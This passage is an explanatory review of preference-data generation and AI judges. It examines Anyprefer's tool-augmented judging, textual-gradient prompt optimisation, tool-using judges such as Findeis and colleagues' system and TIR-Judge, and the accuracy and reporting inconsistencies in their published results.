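The first came from Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. They start with a rough prompt for a task such as detecting hate speech, and examples with known answers. They run the model with this prompt on a batch of examples, then show it some of its errors and ask it to describe what is wrong with the prompt. They call this written criticism the gradient. In a separate request, they ask the model to edit the prompt to fix the problems. The model's output determines the size of the edit, so nothing corresponds directly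 to $\eta$.

Pryzant and colleagues produce many new versions of the prompt, including paraphrases, test them on labelled examples, keep the best four and repeat. On four classification tasks, this improved on the starting prompt by an average of 15.3 per cent.

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to systems that chain together several models or programs. It uses "gradients" as a metaphor for written feedback. If one model answers a question and another evaluates the answer, TextGrad first requests ways to improve the answer, then uses that criticism to request ways to improve the prompt. A final request produces the new prompt. In one example, the starting prompt contained instructions to think step by step and give a numerical answer. The rewritten prompt contained instructions to list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities and double-check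 the total, and accuracy rose from 77.8 to 91.9 per cent.

Both earlier methods give feedback as written criticism, but in Anyprefer's formulas the feedback is a number. A low number shows that a pair is poor but not what to change, so the model that rewrites the prompts presumably also sees the pair or the rater's reasons. Pryzant and colleagues also choose between prompts by testing them against known answers, whereas Anyprefer uses new prompts immediately and checks them only by rating the next pair.

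It is hard to tell from *Anyprefer* how the rewriting worked in practice. The appendix prints the prompts for judging answers, merging tool results and rating pairs, but not one for rewriting, and the paper gives no value for the threshold for rejecting a pair. Another team could rebuild the judge fairly closely, but would have to guess when to reject a pair and what to do next.

### Whether the feedback has to be right

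In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found no significant drop in accuracy when they deliberately based prompt feedback on wrong answers instead of right ones. If written feedback worked like a gradient, the false feedback should have made the prompts worse. They tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. Even after 100 rounds of rewriting with consistently wrong answers, the prompts had not taught the model those answers.

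Melcer and colleagues think the rewriting mostly improves general instructions, such as how to format an answer or when to reason step by step, and rarely draws on particular questions. Asking the model to improve the prompt without giving it any examples raised accuracy on two of the three sets. The feedback still had some value on the logic puzzles, where leaving out the answers made the results clearly worse in the runs that adopted every new prompt without testing it. The main comparisons had about a 79 per cent chance of detecting a large effect, so they could have missed a smaller one.

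This means rewriting could improve Anyprefer's answers even if the pair ratings were inaccurate, so an improvement after rewriting would not show that the ratings were accurate. Inaccurate ratings would still do harm, because a threshold on them decides which pairs the target model trains on.

Melcer and colleagues also traced how a false instruction got into one of their most successful prompts. In the logic puzzles, the model has to work out which of three characters are telling the truth, and sometimes the correct answer for one of them is "unknown". In this run, the model acting as critic wrongly claimed that all three characters in a puzzle were truthful, when one character's status was impossible to determine. Later feedback turned this into a general rule, and the final prompt included the false statement that such puzzles always have definite answers. This raised accuracy because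 the model solving the puzzles had been answering "unknown" too often.

Something similar could happen in Anyprefer. If the pair rater preferred confident answers, the judge's prompt might gain an instruction to mark down any expression of doubt. The target model would then learn from the accepted pairs to sound certain, and the problem would not show in the ratings because those pairs would score highly.

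*TextualVerifier* (2025) adds a check for faulty feedback to TextGrad. It breaks the reasoning into steps, generates several versions of each and takes a majority vote. In its best setting, the method raised accuracy from 68.2 to 70.4 per cent, using an average of 5.9 model calls. Like the agreement checks for self-rewarding, voting can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently.

### Models and tools in the four applications

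Zhou and colleagues used the same framework for four kinds of task, with different models and tools for each.

| Application | Target model | What the judge can use | Source of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama-2-7B-chat | DuckDuckGo web search; FsfairX, a trained reward model | Target model |
| Everyday images | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Florence-2-large (detects objects); BLIP-2 (writes short captions); Grounded SAM (detects and outlines objects) | Target model |
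| Medical images | LLaVA-Med v1.5 | MiniGPT-Med, MedVInT and CheXagent, three medical image models | The reference answer |
| Robot control | A model that outputs control sequences | Cost functions that the judge writes | Target model |

Anyprefer used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to judge text and both kinds of image, and to rate the pairs. GPT-4o was far more capable than any of the three target models it judged. Anyprefer therefore differs from self-rewarding in both the strength of the judge and the judge's access to tools, and comparing the complete systems can't separate their effects.

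For text, only the web search can provide new facts. FsfairX returns a score, which is a judgment of an answer's quality. According to the model card for sfairXC's *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM v0.1*, developers can use it for iterative DPO, so it could have ranked the five answers without GPT-4o. It is based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so its weights differ from those of both the target and the judge. In Zhou and colleagues' general formula, each tool receives only the prompt. That suits a search engine, but a reward model also needs the answer as input to score it.

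The image tools provide more direct evidence. In an example on the poster, the question is which fruits are in the top right compartment of a lunchbox. One answer is pineapple and oranges, and the other is kiwis and a grapefruit. An object detector can label the items in that part of the picture and give their positions, so the judge can check each answer against evidence that doesn't depend on how fluent or confident the answer sounds.

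In medicine, Anyprefer uses reference answers as the preferred answers and takes only the rejected answers from the target model, because Zhou and colleagues considered current medical models too weak to write good preferred answers. The judge therefore doesn't select the preferred answer. This makes the labels much less likely to be wrong, since a reference answer will nearly always be better than the worst of five attempts. But most of the information in such a pair comes from the reference, so although the medical tests showed the largest average gain of the four applications, that gain is weak evidence that tools help a judge choose between a model's own answers.

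In the robot task, a calculation replaces the judge's opinion. The judge writes cost functions, which are formulas that give a higher number to a worse trajectory, or path of movement. For a robot that has to put a cup on a shelf, a cost function might add the cup's final distance from the shelf to a penalty for hitting anything on the way. A program can apply the formula to every trajectory in the same way, so wording and length don't affect the score. But it will apply a mistake in the formula just as consistently. If the judge forgot the collision penalty, the labels could favour fast, careless movements every time.

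### Which parts could remove a bias and which could add one

In Anyprefer, only evidence from outside the target model and GPT-4o, such as a current web page or an object detector's output, could correct a mistake that both models make.

Using a judge with different weights helps in a more limited way. GPT-4o is less likely than Llama 2 to favour a Llama 2 answer for being familiar text, and training the target doesn't change GPT-4o's biases. But GPT-4o may share some of the target's mistakes, and any consistent bias it has, such as towards polished answers, will still compound over repeated rounds.

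The tools can introduce errors. A search may return an outdated or false page, and a captioning model may describe an object that isn't in the picture. Such errors could be more damaging than a judge's unaided guess, because the judge may treat them as evidence. Consulting several tools helps if they fail on different cases, but three medical models trained on similar scans might all miss the same condition.

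The pair rating is the weakest check in the text application, because GPT-4o rates pairs that GPT-4o has chosen. If the judge chose an answer for its style, the rater will probably favour it for the same reason. In Zhou and colleagues' notation, the rating also depends only on the two answers, not on the tools' results. If the rater does work without those results, it could undo a correction that a tool had made possible. Suppose GPT-4o would answer from memory that Jupiter has the most moons but, as the judge, uses the search result and chooses Saturn. As the rater, without that result, it may treat the pair as mislabelled and rate it low. The system would then rewrite the prompts and try again, and a pair with Jupiter as the chosen answer would be more likely to pass. Giving the rater the judge's notes would reduce this risk, and testing it on pairs with known answers would show how often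 it happens.

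## What Anyprefer's results show

Zhou and colleagues report average improvements of 18.55 per cent on text, 3.66 per cent on everyday images, 30.05 per cent on medical images and 16.00 per cent on robot control. The text results show most clearly how much each component contributes. On school mathematics, the stronger judge and the tools each account for about half of the gain, and the prompt feedback adds almost nothing. The results don't show which tool helped, and some of the figures for the other applications contradict each other.

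### What the headline percentages measure

The text figure is a relative rise in the average of three scores: GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of science questions. The average went from 51.48 to 61.03, so the calculation is

$$\frac{61.03 - 51.48}{51.48} = \frac{9.55}{51.48} = 18.55\%$$

The model answered about 9.5 more questions correctly in every hundred. More than half of that gain came from GSM8K, where its score rose by 15.7 points, while its ARC scores rose by about 6.5 points on average.

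The abstract describes the 18.55 per cent as an average over five datasets, but these three scores are enough to reproduce it. That figure leaves out AlpacaEval, where a language model picks the winners. Including AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate as a fourth score would have raised the relative improvement to about 27 per cent.

The robot figure is a rise of 16 percentage points, not a relative gain of 16 per cent. For example, a robot that improved from 30 to 46 successes in a hundred attempts would gain 16 points, which is a relative gain of 53 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, which Zhou and colleagues presented at a 2024 workshop, listed all four gains without per cent signs and gave the robot gain as 14.50. The conference paper gives 16.00 in its abstract but still gives 14.50 in its introduction.

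| Application | Reported gain | What the scores give | Rounds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 18.55% | Relative rise from 51.48 to 61.03 | 1 |
| Everyday images | 3.66% | Relative rise from 67.15 to 69.61, after rescaling one test | 3 |
| Medical images | 30.05% | 31.05% | 3 |
| Robot control | 16.00% | 16 percentage points | 3 |

The medical discrepancy is probably a typing error and makes little difference. The number of training rounds matters more. The text model had one round and the others had three, so the four gains are weak evidence of which application suits the method best.

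### Judge, tools and feedback on text

On text tasks, Zhou and colleagues compared the starting model, Llama-2-7B-chat, with four trained versions. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and each reported GSM8K score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers.

| | GSM8K | Correct answers | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.44% | 296 | 5.20% |
| Self-rewarding | 23.20% | 306 | 3.28% |
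| GPT-4o as judge | 30.10% | 397 | 3.99% |
| GPT-4o with tools | 37.53% | 495 | 18.96% |
| GPT-4o with tools and feedback | 38.14% | 503 | 19.25% |

Self-rewarding barely changed the mathematics score and lowered the win rate. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model was ten times as large and did much better on AlpacaEval, though its score was not corrected for length. The poor result is therefore fair evidence only against self-rewarding with a small 2023 model.

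Replacing the self-judge with GPT-4o raised the number of correct answers from 306 to 397. GPT-4o can solve nearly all school mathematics problems, so it can recognise correct answers that Llama 2 would miss. GPT-4o may also have produced more usable preference pairs, because a weak judge often gives every answer the same score.

On AlpacaEval, the better judge raised the win rate by only 0.7 points over self-rewarding, leaving it 1.2 points below the starting model's. A drop that small could be chance, since AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts. But it is odd that there was no gain over the starting model, because a version of GPT-4 judges the responses on AlpacaEval and might be expected to favor similar responses to GPT-4o.

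Adding the tools made the largest difference. The model answered 98 more mathematics questions correctly, and its AlpacaEval win rate rose by 15 points, to nearly five times the rate with GPT-4o alone. Feedback then added eight correct answers and 0.3 points to the win rate, but differences this small could easily come from chance.

These steps divide the GSM8K gain into 7.66 points for the judge, 7.43 for the tools and 0.61 for the feedback. The division depends on the order in which the components were added. For instance, if the reward model alone could have picked pairs nearly as well as the complete system, adding it first would have left little of the gain to attribute to GPT-4o.

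All these scores are low by current standards. Qwen3 8B, a similar-sized model from 2025, had a length-controlled win rate of 52.4 per cent before SERL training. A stronger target model makes fewer mistakes that GPT-4o can catch, so the same judge might help it much less.

### Which tool did the work

Zhou and colleagues added web search and the FsfairX reward model at the same time, so the gains of 7.43 points on GSM8K and 15 points on AlpacaEval could come from either tool or from the combination.

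On school mathematics, the reward model is the more likely cause. A typical GSM8K problem is about how many eggs someone sells or how long a journey takes, and the question contains all the necessary facts. A web search could help with the method or find a copy of the problem with its solution, but it can't give the judge much information about a made-up situation. A reward model scores the answer itself and may have learned to recognise sound working.

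FsfairX might also help by separating answers that GPT-4o scores equally. GPT-4o scores in whole numbers, so it may give five answers from the same model a 7. FsfairX gives finer scores, so it could still pick out a best and a worst answer. This might also explain why GPT-4o alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate so little, since answers there more often differ in quality by degrees. Without the scores for individual pairs, this is only a guess.

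*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses FsfairX without Anyprefer's search or judge to measure how well answers in preference data satisfy their instructions. FsfairX gave fewer extremely low scores and steadier score gaps between answers than alternative reward models, both of which a developer would want in a tool that breaks close ties.

The reward model also brings human preferences into a system meant to avoid the cost of human labels. Its training data included three public collections, and *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which describes the training, lists who labelled each one.

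| Training data | Labelled by | Pairs | Average length of preferred answer, in tokens | Average length of rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | 115,396 | 82.2 | 73.6 |
| SHP | People | 93,301 | 173.6 | 88.8 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 340,025 | 279.5 | 211.1 |

People therefore labelled more than 200,000 of these pairs. Anyprefer needs no new human labels for text, which saves work for a developer who can download the reward model. But its results don't show that a system built without any human preference data would work as well.

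GPT-4 labelled the other 62 per cent of the pairs, so FsfairX is less independent of GPT-4o than its different weights suggest. Liu and colleagues' experiments showed that a model trained on GPT-4's verdicts can also learn to overrate GPT-4's style. Another version of GPT-4 picks the winners on AlpacaEval, so some of the 15-point rise may come from answers that match the preferences of this family of models. But GPT-4o alone produced no such rise, so shared preferences can't easily explain all of it. They also can't explain the GSM8K gain, because that test compares answers with known solutions.

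The preferred answers are longer on average in all three collections, and nearly twice as long in SHP. A reward model could learn from this to favour length, and the target model could then acquire the same bias. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate removes much of the benefit of longer answers, so length is unlikely to be the main reason for the rise there.

### Everyday and medical images

On everyday images, the average rose by only 2.46 points after three rounds, and some individual scores did not rise. The average is also hard to interpret because one of the tests, MME, doesn't use a percentage scale. It gives a perception score out of 2,000 and a cognition score out of 800. The headline gain of 3.66 per cent can be reproduced by dividing the perception score by 16 and the cognition score by 4, which makes their maximums 125 and 200.

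Cognition therefore counts twice as much in the average as an ordinary percentage score. If a model gained 40 points on cognition, which is 5 per cent of the maximum, its rescaled score would rise by 10. That alone would raise the average of nine scores by 1.1 points, nearly half of the reported gain. Dividing the MME perception score by 20 and the cognition score by 8 would have turned both into percentages and made the average easier to interpret.

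Small gains can be useful, especially if a model makes fewer false claims about what is in a picture. But changes this small are weak evidence that any one part of the system helps.

In medicine, the tools added little and the feedback added much more, the reverse of the pattern for text. This is partly because the reference answers were used as the preferred ones, so the judge only had to choose which of the target model's five answers to reject. Suppose the reference answer is that a scan shows fluid around the left lung, and the target model's answers range from "no abnormality" to fluid around the wrong lung. All of these are wrong, so any of them can serve as the rejected answer, and a tool that helps the judge pick the worst one barely changes the label's accuracy.

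Feedback can change what the five answers contain. A rewritten prompt might lead the target to write a detailed description with one error, and the contrast with the reference would then train it to avoid that error rather than just to write more. This could plausibly explain the larger effect, but the rewriting may just have improved the general instructions, as in Melcer and colleagues' experiments.

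Anyprefer doesn't specify how many rounds of training were used in its ablations, which are tests that remove a component to see what it contributes. If the complete system had three rounds and the version without feedback had fewer, some of the apparent effect of feedback would come from the extra training.

The medical ablation also contains an error. The summary table gives the version with neither tools nor feedback the same average as the model before any preference training, but the detailed scores for that version average 24.73. The starting model's average was probably copied into the wrong row. The error makes it look as if training on reference answers had no effect on the average without tools or feedback.

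Even if the averages were correct, the medical results wouldn't show how much the judge helped. To measure this, the team could have paired each reference answer with a randomly chosen answer from the target model. If a model trained on those pairs had improved as much, the reference answers alone would explain the gain.

### Duplicate figures in the robot results

The robot ablations have a more serious problem. One table in the appendix shows the full system's results after each round of training, and another shows results with components removed. All eight figures for the version without tools are identical to those for the full system after its first round.

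Two separately trained models would almost never match so closely. Even if each figure could take only five values, all equally likely and independent of the others, two runs would agree on all eight about once in 390,000 attempts. Someone may have copied the wrong row into the ablation table. Or the first round of the full system may have run without tools and been used for both results, which would make the "full system" label wrong for that round. Either way, readers can't use the comparison to measure what the tools contributed until the team explains the match.

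The averages don't match either. In the summary of the ablations, the three reduced versions of the system average 28.0, 30.5 and 40.5. In the detailed results, the same versions average 32.0, 37.0 and 43.5. The gap between the weakest version and the next is 2.5 points in the summary table and 5.0 in the detailed one, so a reader could get very different estimates of how much one component helps.

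The full system may still have improved the robot model, because the 16-point gain comes from comparing that system with the starting model and doesn't depend on the ablation rows. But the robot experiment can't support a claim about cost functions. This is a pity, because the robot task would have been a good test of whether a calculation makes a better judge than a language model.

### How accurate the judge was

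Zhou and colleagues also measured the judges' accuracy directly, which is better evidence about the tools than a score after training. They report 67.2 per cent for the comparison judge and 89.6 per cent for Anyprefer's. But they tested the two on different sets of 100 examples, so some of the difference may come from one set being easier.

Neither figure can be a count of correct examples out of 100, because 67.2 and 89.6 aren't whole numbers. Both would fit a total of 500 judgments, with 336 and 448 correct. The target model writes five answers to each question, so the team may have counted every answer separately. The paper doesn't explain how the team calculated the figures.

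If that is what happened, the 500 judgments are not independent, because a judge that misinterprets a question will probably misjudge several of its answers. Treating each set as only 100 independent examples gives the 22-point gap a 95 per cent margin of error of about 11 points, so the true advantage could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, provided that both sets were random samples from the same pool.

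The team could easily have avoided this uncertainty by giving both judges the same 200 examples. They could then also have counted how often the tools corrected a mistake and how often they introduced one. Suppose that, out of 100 judgments, the tools corrected 30 and introduced errors in 8. Accuracy would rise by 22 points, but a developer could learn from the 8 new errors when to distrust the tools.

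Accuracy on single answers also differs from accuracy on preference labels. If 89.6 per cent is the rate for single answers and the errors are independent, the judge would be right about both answers in a pair only about 80 per cent of the time. Label accuracy could be lower than that, because choosing the highest of five scores tends to pick an answer that the judge has overrated. It could also be higher, because a judge can score both answers slightly wrong and still rank them correctly.

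### The 58,000-pair dataset

The team collected its accepted pairs in a dataset called Anyprefer-V1. To check the dataset's quality, it had people rate 800 of the pairs, had GPT-4o score the data, and calculated measures of diversity.

The human ratings are the most informative of these because they don't depend on GPT-4o. A random sample of 800 pairs is large enough for a good overall estimate. If people approved of 90 per cent of the pairs, for example, the margin of error would be about 2 points. With 200 pairs from each of the four applications, the margin for each would be about 4 points, which is still small enough to detect a serious problem.

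An overall rating can hide differences between applications. People should find the medical pairs reliable even if the judge did a poor job, because of the reference answers. A high average that includes those pairs is therefore weaker evidence that the text pairs are reliable, since the judge chose both answers in them. To measure what the tools contributed, people would also need to rate pairs made without tools in the same way.

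GPT-4o's scores add little evidence of the dataset's quality, because Anyprefer had already used GPT-4o's ratings to remove the pairs it rated poorly. The remaining pairs would score well with GPT-4o even if it had a consistent bias. A different model, or problems with known answers, would have been a better check.

Diversity is useful in training data, since 58,000 variations on one question would teach a model very little, but it doesn't show whether the labels are right. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every pair would leave the variety of questions and answers unchanged, yet the data would train models to give worse answers. A diversity score for the whole dataset could also be high simply because it mixes science questions with photographs, chest scans and robot movements.

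### Does a higher pair rating mean better training data?

The feedback loop is based on the assumption that pairs with higher ratings will improve the target model more. As evidence, Zhou and colleagues show that the average rating and the model's performance both rose over three rounds.

Three rounds are too few to establish a connection between the ratings and the model's performance. If each measure independently put the rounds in a random order, the two orders would match one time in six. The ratings and performance are also likely to rise together for other reasons. The model gets more training in each round, which can improve its performance, and the system keeps rewriting prompts to raise the ratings. Anything else that grew from round to round, such as the total number of training steps, would show the same relationship with performance.

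Pair ratings could also rise while the data got worse. Something similar happened in the self-rewarding run on Mistral 7B Instruct, where the raw win rate kept rising while the length-controlled win rate fell.

A stronger test would compare high-rated and low-rated pairs from the same round. The team could take equal numbers of each, all made from one version of the model, train a separate copy of that version on each group, and test both copies on questions with known answers. If the high-rated pairs produced a clearly better model, that would show that the rating identifies better training data. Both groups should cover similar questions, because otherwise the rating might only be separating easy subjects from hard ones.

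Feedback, which includes rejecting low-rated pairs and trying again, seems to matter little for text tasks. It led to only eight more correct answers on GSM8K.

### The comparisons that are missing

The most useful addition to the text experiment would be a condition with GPT-4o and the reward model but without search. The table shows where it would fit.

| Judge | Web search | FsfairX | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
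| GPT-4o | No | No | 30.10% |
| GPT-4o | No | Yes | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | 37.53% |
| None | No | Yes | Not reported |

If GPT-4o with FsfairX scored about 37 per cent, search would have added almost nothing to the mathematics score. If it scored about 30 per cent, the gain would depend on search, either alone or combined with the reward model. The last row would test whether the system needs GPT-4o. FsfairX has about 8 billion parameters and can run locally, so a good result in that row would make the procedure much cheaper.

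GSM8K is a poor test of search, though, so the same comparison should include factual questions like the one about moons, where search might help a great deal even if it does nothing for mathematics. The team could also record how often search changed GPT-4o's choice, and check those cases against known answers. If search changed only one label in a hundred, it could hardly explain a large gain, however accurate the pages were.

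For text, Zhou and colleagues also don't compare their pairs with human-labelled ones. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a different method, CAPS. CAPS starts from a written standard of quality, generates prompts and answers to fit it, and scores each answer separately for meeting the standard and for overall quality. Training on 20,000 of these general-purpose pairs gave better results than training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 on four tests: two of instruction-following, one of creative writing, and AlpacaEval. This supports the idea that synthetic pairs can compete with human ones, but it doesn't test Anyprefer.

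Even that comparison changes several things at once, because the two datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels. For Anyprefer, people could label the same sets of five answers that GPT-4o judged. Training one copy of Llama 2 on each set of labels would then show how much using GPT-4o's labels instead of human ones helps or hurts.

No independent team appears to have published a replication, and neither the code nor Anyprefer-V1 appears to be public. Other researchers can therefore try the general method, but they can't easily check the duplicated robot figures or find out which labels the tools changed. They would learn more from seeing what GPT-4o chose in each case, with and without each tool's results, than from another training run.

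## Whether search and code execution make AI judges more accurate

Anyprefer gave its text judge both web search and a trained reward model, so its results don't show how much each contributed. A more direct test is to compare how often a judge picks the better answer with and without a tool, using pairs of answers for which the researchers already know which is better.

Themis, the reward model in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2023), was an early judge that could run code and search the web. It needs a custom architecture and its own fine-tuning, so developers can't attach its tools to a closed model such as GPT-4o. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Findeis, Weers and colleagues built tools that work with an existing judge. They also tried Themis on their own test pairs, and it did no better than chance, though they caution that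 their set-up may have been at fault. Themis's code tool also needs ready-made unit tests (small checks of a program's output), which ordinary preference pairs don't include.

### How the system chooses and uses a tool

Before judging a pair of answers, the system has a language model respond to a few questions about each one. The only question for the code tool is whether running code might help. For web search, the model reports whether the text contains checkable facts and whether it reads like a wiki page, and rates from 0 to 5 how confident it is that a search would help. If no tool seems useful, the system passes the pair to an ordinary judge. If a tool seems useful for only one of the two answers, the system uses its tools with 50% probability.

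The fact checker splits an answer into separate claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, and searches the web for evidence. A language model then judges whether the results support the claim. The default limit is three searches per claim, so an answer with 20 claims could need 60 searches.

The code checker uses OpenAI's code interpreter to test a program, and the interpreter can write its own unit tests. The maths checker uses the same interpreter with a prompt about checking solutions, because the general version did poorly on maths in early trials.

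A language model then receives a final prompt containing both answers and the tools' findings, with instructions to explain its choice and name the better answer. The fact checker passes on only a tick or a cross beside each claim, so the prompt doesn't include the web pages.

### What the tools added

Findeis and colleagues made three new sets of answer pairs, partly because judges already scored close to 100 per cent on some existing sets. For long factual answers, they had GPT-4o mini answer 100 questions twice and planted one to three errors, such as a wrong date, in one answer of each pair. For programming, they paired working solutions to 310 competition problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. For mathematics, they paired GPT-4o's wrong answers to 116 GSM8K problems with the published solutions. They also used RewardMATH, an existing set of 483 harder problems.

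The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer. The short prompt only asks which text is better. The ArenaHard prompt gives longer instructions and has the judge write its own answer first.

| Test pairs | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |
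| Competition programming | GPT-3.5 Turbo, short prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, short prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 87.9% | 92.6% |

On the factual pairs, the longer prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 15 points without any search. The tool system scored only 2 points higher. The tool system also makes the model explain its choice before naming a winner, so some of its 18-point lead over the short prompt may come from the explanation. A developer who tested search only against the short prompt would greatly overestimate how much search helps. Three human annotators picked the right answer about 77 per cent of the time when they didn't call a tie, so GPT-4o with a good prompt already matched them.

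The case for tools is much stronger in programming. The unaided judges were right on only 26 to 42 per cent of pairs, whereas guessing would have been right about half the time. They must have preferred something about the broken programs, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that it was the familiar style of GPT-4's code. Running the programs overcame this preference. The gain would probably be smaller in self-rewarding, where one model writes both answers.

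The mathematics results conflict. Tools helped on RewardMATH, although the tool system ran only once on that benchmark. On the 116 GSM8K problems, the ArenaHard prompt without tools beat every version with tools, and the versions with tools were right only about 56 per cent of the time. Two of the published solutions to these problems were wrong, too few to explain the result.

One of these problems suggests why code might not help. Carlos plants a lemon tree for $90. It grows seven lemons a year, which he sells for $1.50 each, and costs $3 a year to look after. How many years will it take before he starts earning money on it? Both answers correctly divide $90 by his yearly profit of $7.50 to get 12. GPT-4o's answer stops there, but the published solution is 13 because Carlos only breaks even in year 12. A program that repeats the division will print 12 and appear to confirm the wrong answer,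 since the mistake is in reading the question. A judge that misreads the question will make the same mistake in its code.

Giving GPT-4o a search tool and a code interpreter without the surrounding steps did not noticeably improve its accuracy on any of the four sets the team tried. With the ArenaHard prompt, the model often failed to give its verdict in a readable format. Newer models may need less guidance.

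### Where the tools did harm

On HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. GPT-4-class judges were already right on more than 97 per cent of these pairs without tools. That left fewer than three mistakes per hundred pairs for a tool to correct, so wrongly overturning even a few correct verdicts could lower accuracy overall.

On general conversation and safety questions, which the tools were not meant for, accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The system still used a tool on about a quarter of these pairs. Findeis and colleagues read 30 of the failures and found that the system had picked an unsuitable tool in at least nine. Some involved dangerous requests where the better answer was a refusal. The system fact-checked the answers and chose the more accurate one over the refusal, so even correct search results did not help it pick the better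 answer.

In 18 of the 30 cases, the judge was wrong both with and without tools. The researchers conclude that using tools means weighing their benefits against their cost and complexity, and they recommend comparing tools with simpler changes such as a better prompt.

### Training a judge to write code

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained small judges to decide when to use code. Their system, TIR-Judge, first appeared as a preprint in October 2025. During a judgement, it can write a short Python program, read the output and continue reasoning, up to three times. The team, from Emory University and Google, used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

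They trained the judges on about 26,000 examples. People had labelled some of the preferences. For others, the team generated answers and compared them with known solutions, or ran a program to check that they followed instructions. The judge attempts each example eight times, and reinforcement learning makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward for one attempt is

$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9\,[R_f = 1 \text{ and } R_t = 1]\big)$$

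- $R_c$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
- $R_f$ is 1 if the output has the required format.
- $R_t$ is 1 if the code runs without errors and the judge stays within three runs.
- The square bracket equals 1 if both conditions inside it hold, and 0 otherwise.

A correct verdict with faulty code therefore scores 0.1, and a wrong verdict scores 0 however good the code is. For safety and general helpfulness prompts, the judge gets the format point only if it uses no tools. This rule could prevent mistakes like fact-checking an answer that should have been a refusal, but it would also teach the judge not to use a tool to count words when a helpfulness prompt includes a word limit.

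One version, TIR-Judge-Distill, is first trained to imitate about 10,000 judgements from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model with code execution. The team kept only judgements that reached the correct verdict, then applied reinforcement learning. The other version, TIR-Judge-Zero, is trained without a stronger model's judgements. It starts with reinforcement learning, then writes four judgements for each example. From each four, the team kept one that was correct and free of errors, preferring the one with the fewest tool calls. They then fine-tuned the original model on the selected judgements and repeated the reinforcement learning.

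The version without a teacher did about as well as the version with one, and better on some tests. People or known solutions determine which verdicts are correct, so the model is not self-rewarding in the sense of supplying its own labels, and training can contradict its own verdicts. But like *Self-Taught Evaluators*, it can't learn from examples on which every attempt is wrong, because the reinforcement learning skips them.

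### What the 6.4 and 7.7 per cent measure

According to the paper's abstract, TIR-Judge beats strong judges that reason in text without running code by up to 6.4 per cent when scoring single answers and 7.7 per cent when comparing pairs. These figures measure the judge's accuracy, not whether a model trained on its verdicts would improve.

The source of the two numbers is unclear. The results section instead reports leads of 4.8 to 9.9 per cent for single answers and 4.5 to 8.8 per cent for pairs on the PPE Correctness benchmark. The 8.8 is the percentage-point difference between TIR-Judge-Zero 8B, at 75.7 per cent, and RM-R1, a 7B reasoning judge, at 66.9 per cent. Several rival judges can only compare pairs, so the single-answer figure is especially hard to interpret.

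The rival judges also used different base models and training data, so comparing their scores with TIR-Judge's doesn't isolate the effect of running code. Comparing TIR-Judge with its own base model gives a better idea of where it improved. The table shows accuracy on pairs in each part of PPE Correctness.

| | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B with code | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions on length, format and wording | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
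| Mathematics | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| Programming | 57.8% | 54.3% | 68.8% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 73.8% | 72.0% | 76.6% |
| Hard science questions | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.5% |
| Average | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |

Giving the untrained model a code interpreter barely improved its average accuracy. On another test of instruction-following, the tool lowered accuracy from 61.3 to 52.5 per cent. After training, the judge scored 22 points higher than the original on instructions that a program can check, but only about 1 point higher on hard science questions, where the difficulty is usually knowing the science.

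Some of this improvement would have happened without code, because the training examples included similar tasks. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the reinforcement learning on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge that could run code was more accurate on reasoning and instruction-following, while the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the tool itself helped.

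However, running code could not make up for missing knowledge. In a test where the judge picks the best of several answers, TIR-Judge-Zero 8B scored 84.1 per cent on mathematics, compared with 74.9 for Claude Opus 4. On factual questions, it scored 64.8 per cent, compared with 82.7 for Claude.

Larger models may not need this training. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on PPE Correctness rose from 74.8 to 78.0 per cent when the team simply gave it code execution, which put it ahead of every version of TIR-Judge. But its score on RewardBench, a broader test, fell from 93.4 to 90.1 per cent. The team found that the model sometimes kept calling the tool until it reached the limit and never finished its judgement.

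### A count that overturns a verdict, and a search that could mislead one

One prompt in Xu and colleagues' tests asks for a letter to a friend, written entirely in capitals, in which the letter O appears at least 40 times. The untrained Qwen3 8B counted the Os by reading. It counted one in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and reached totals of 23 for the first response and 20 for the second. It concluded that both had failed, but chose the second because it was closer to the instructions and more detailed. The judgement looks careful because it includes a tally for each sentence, and a person checking it quickly might well accept it.

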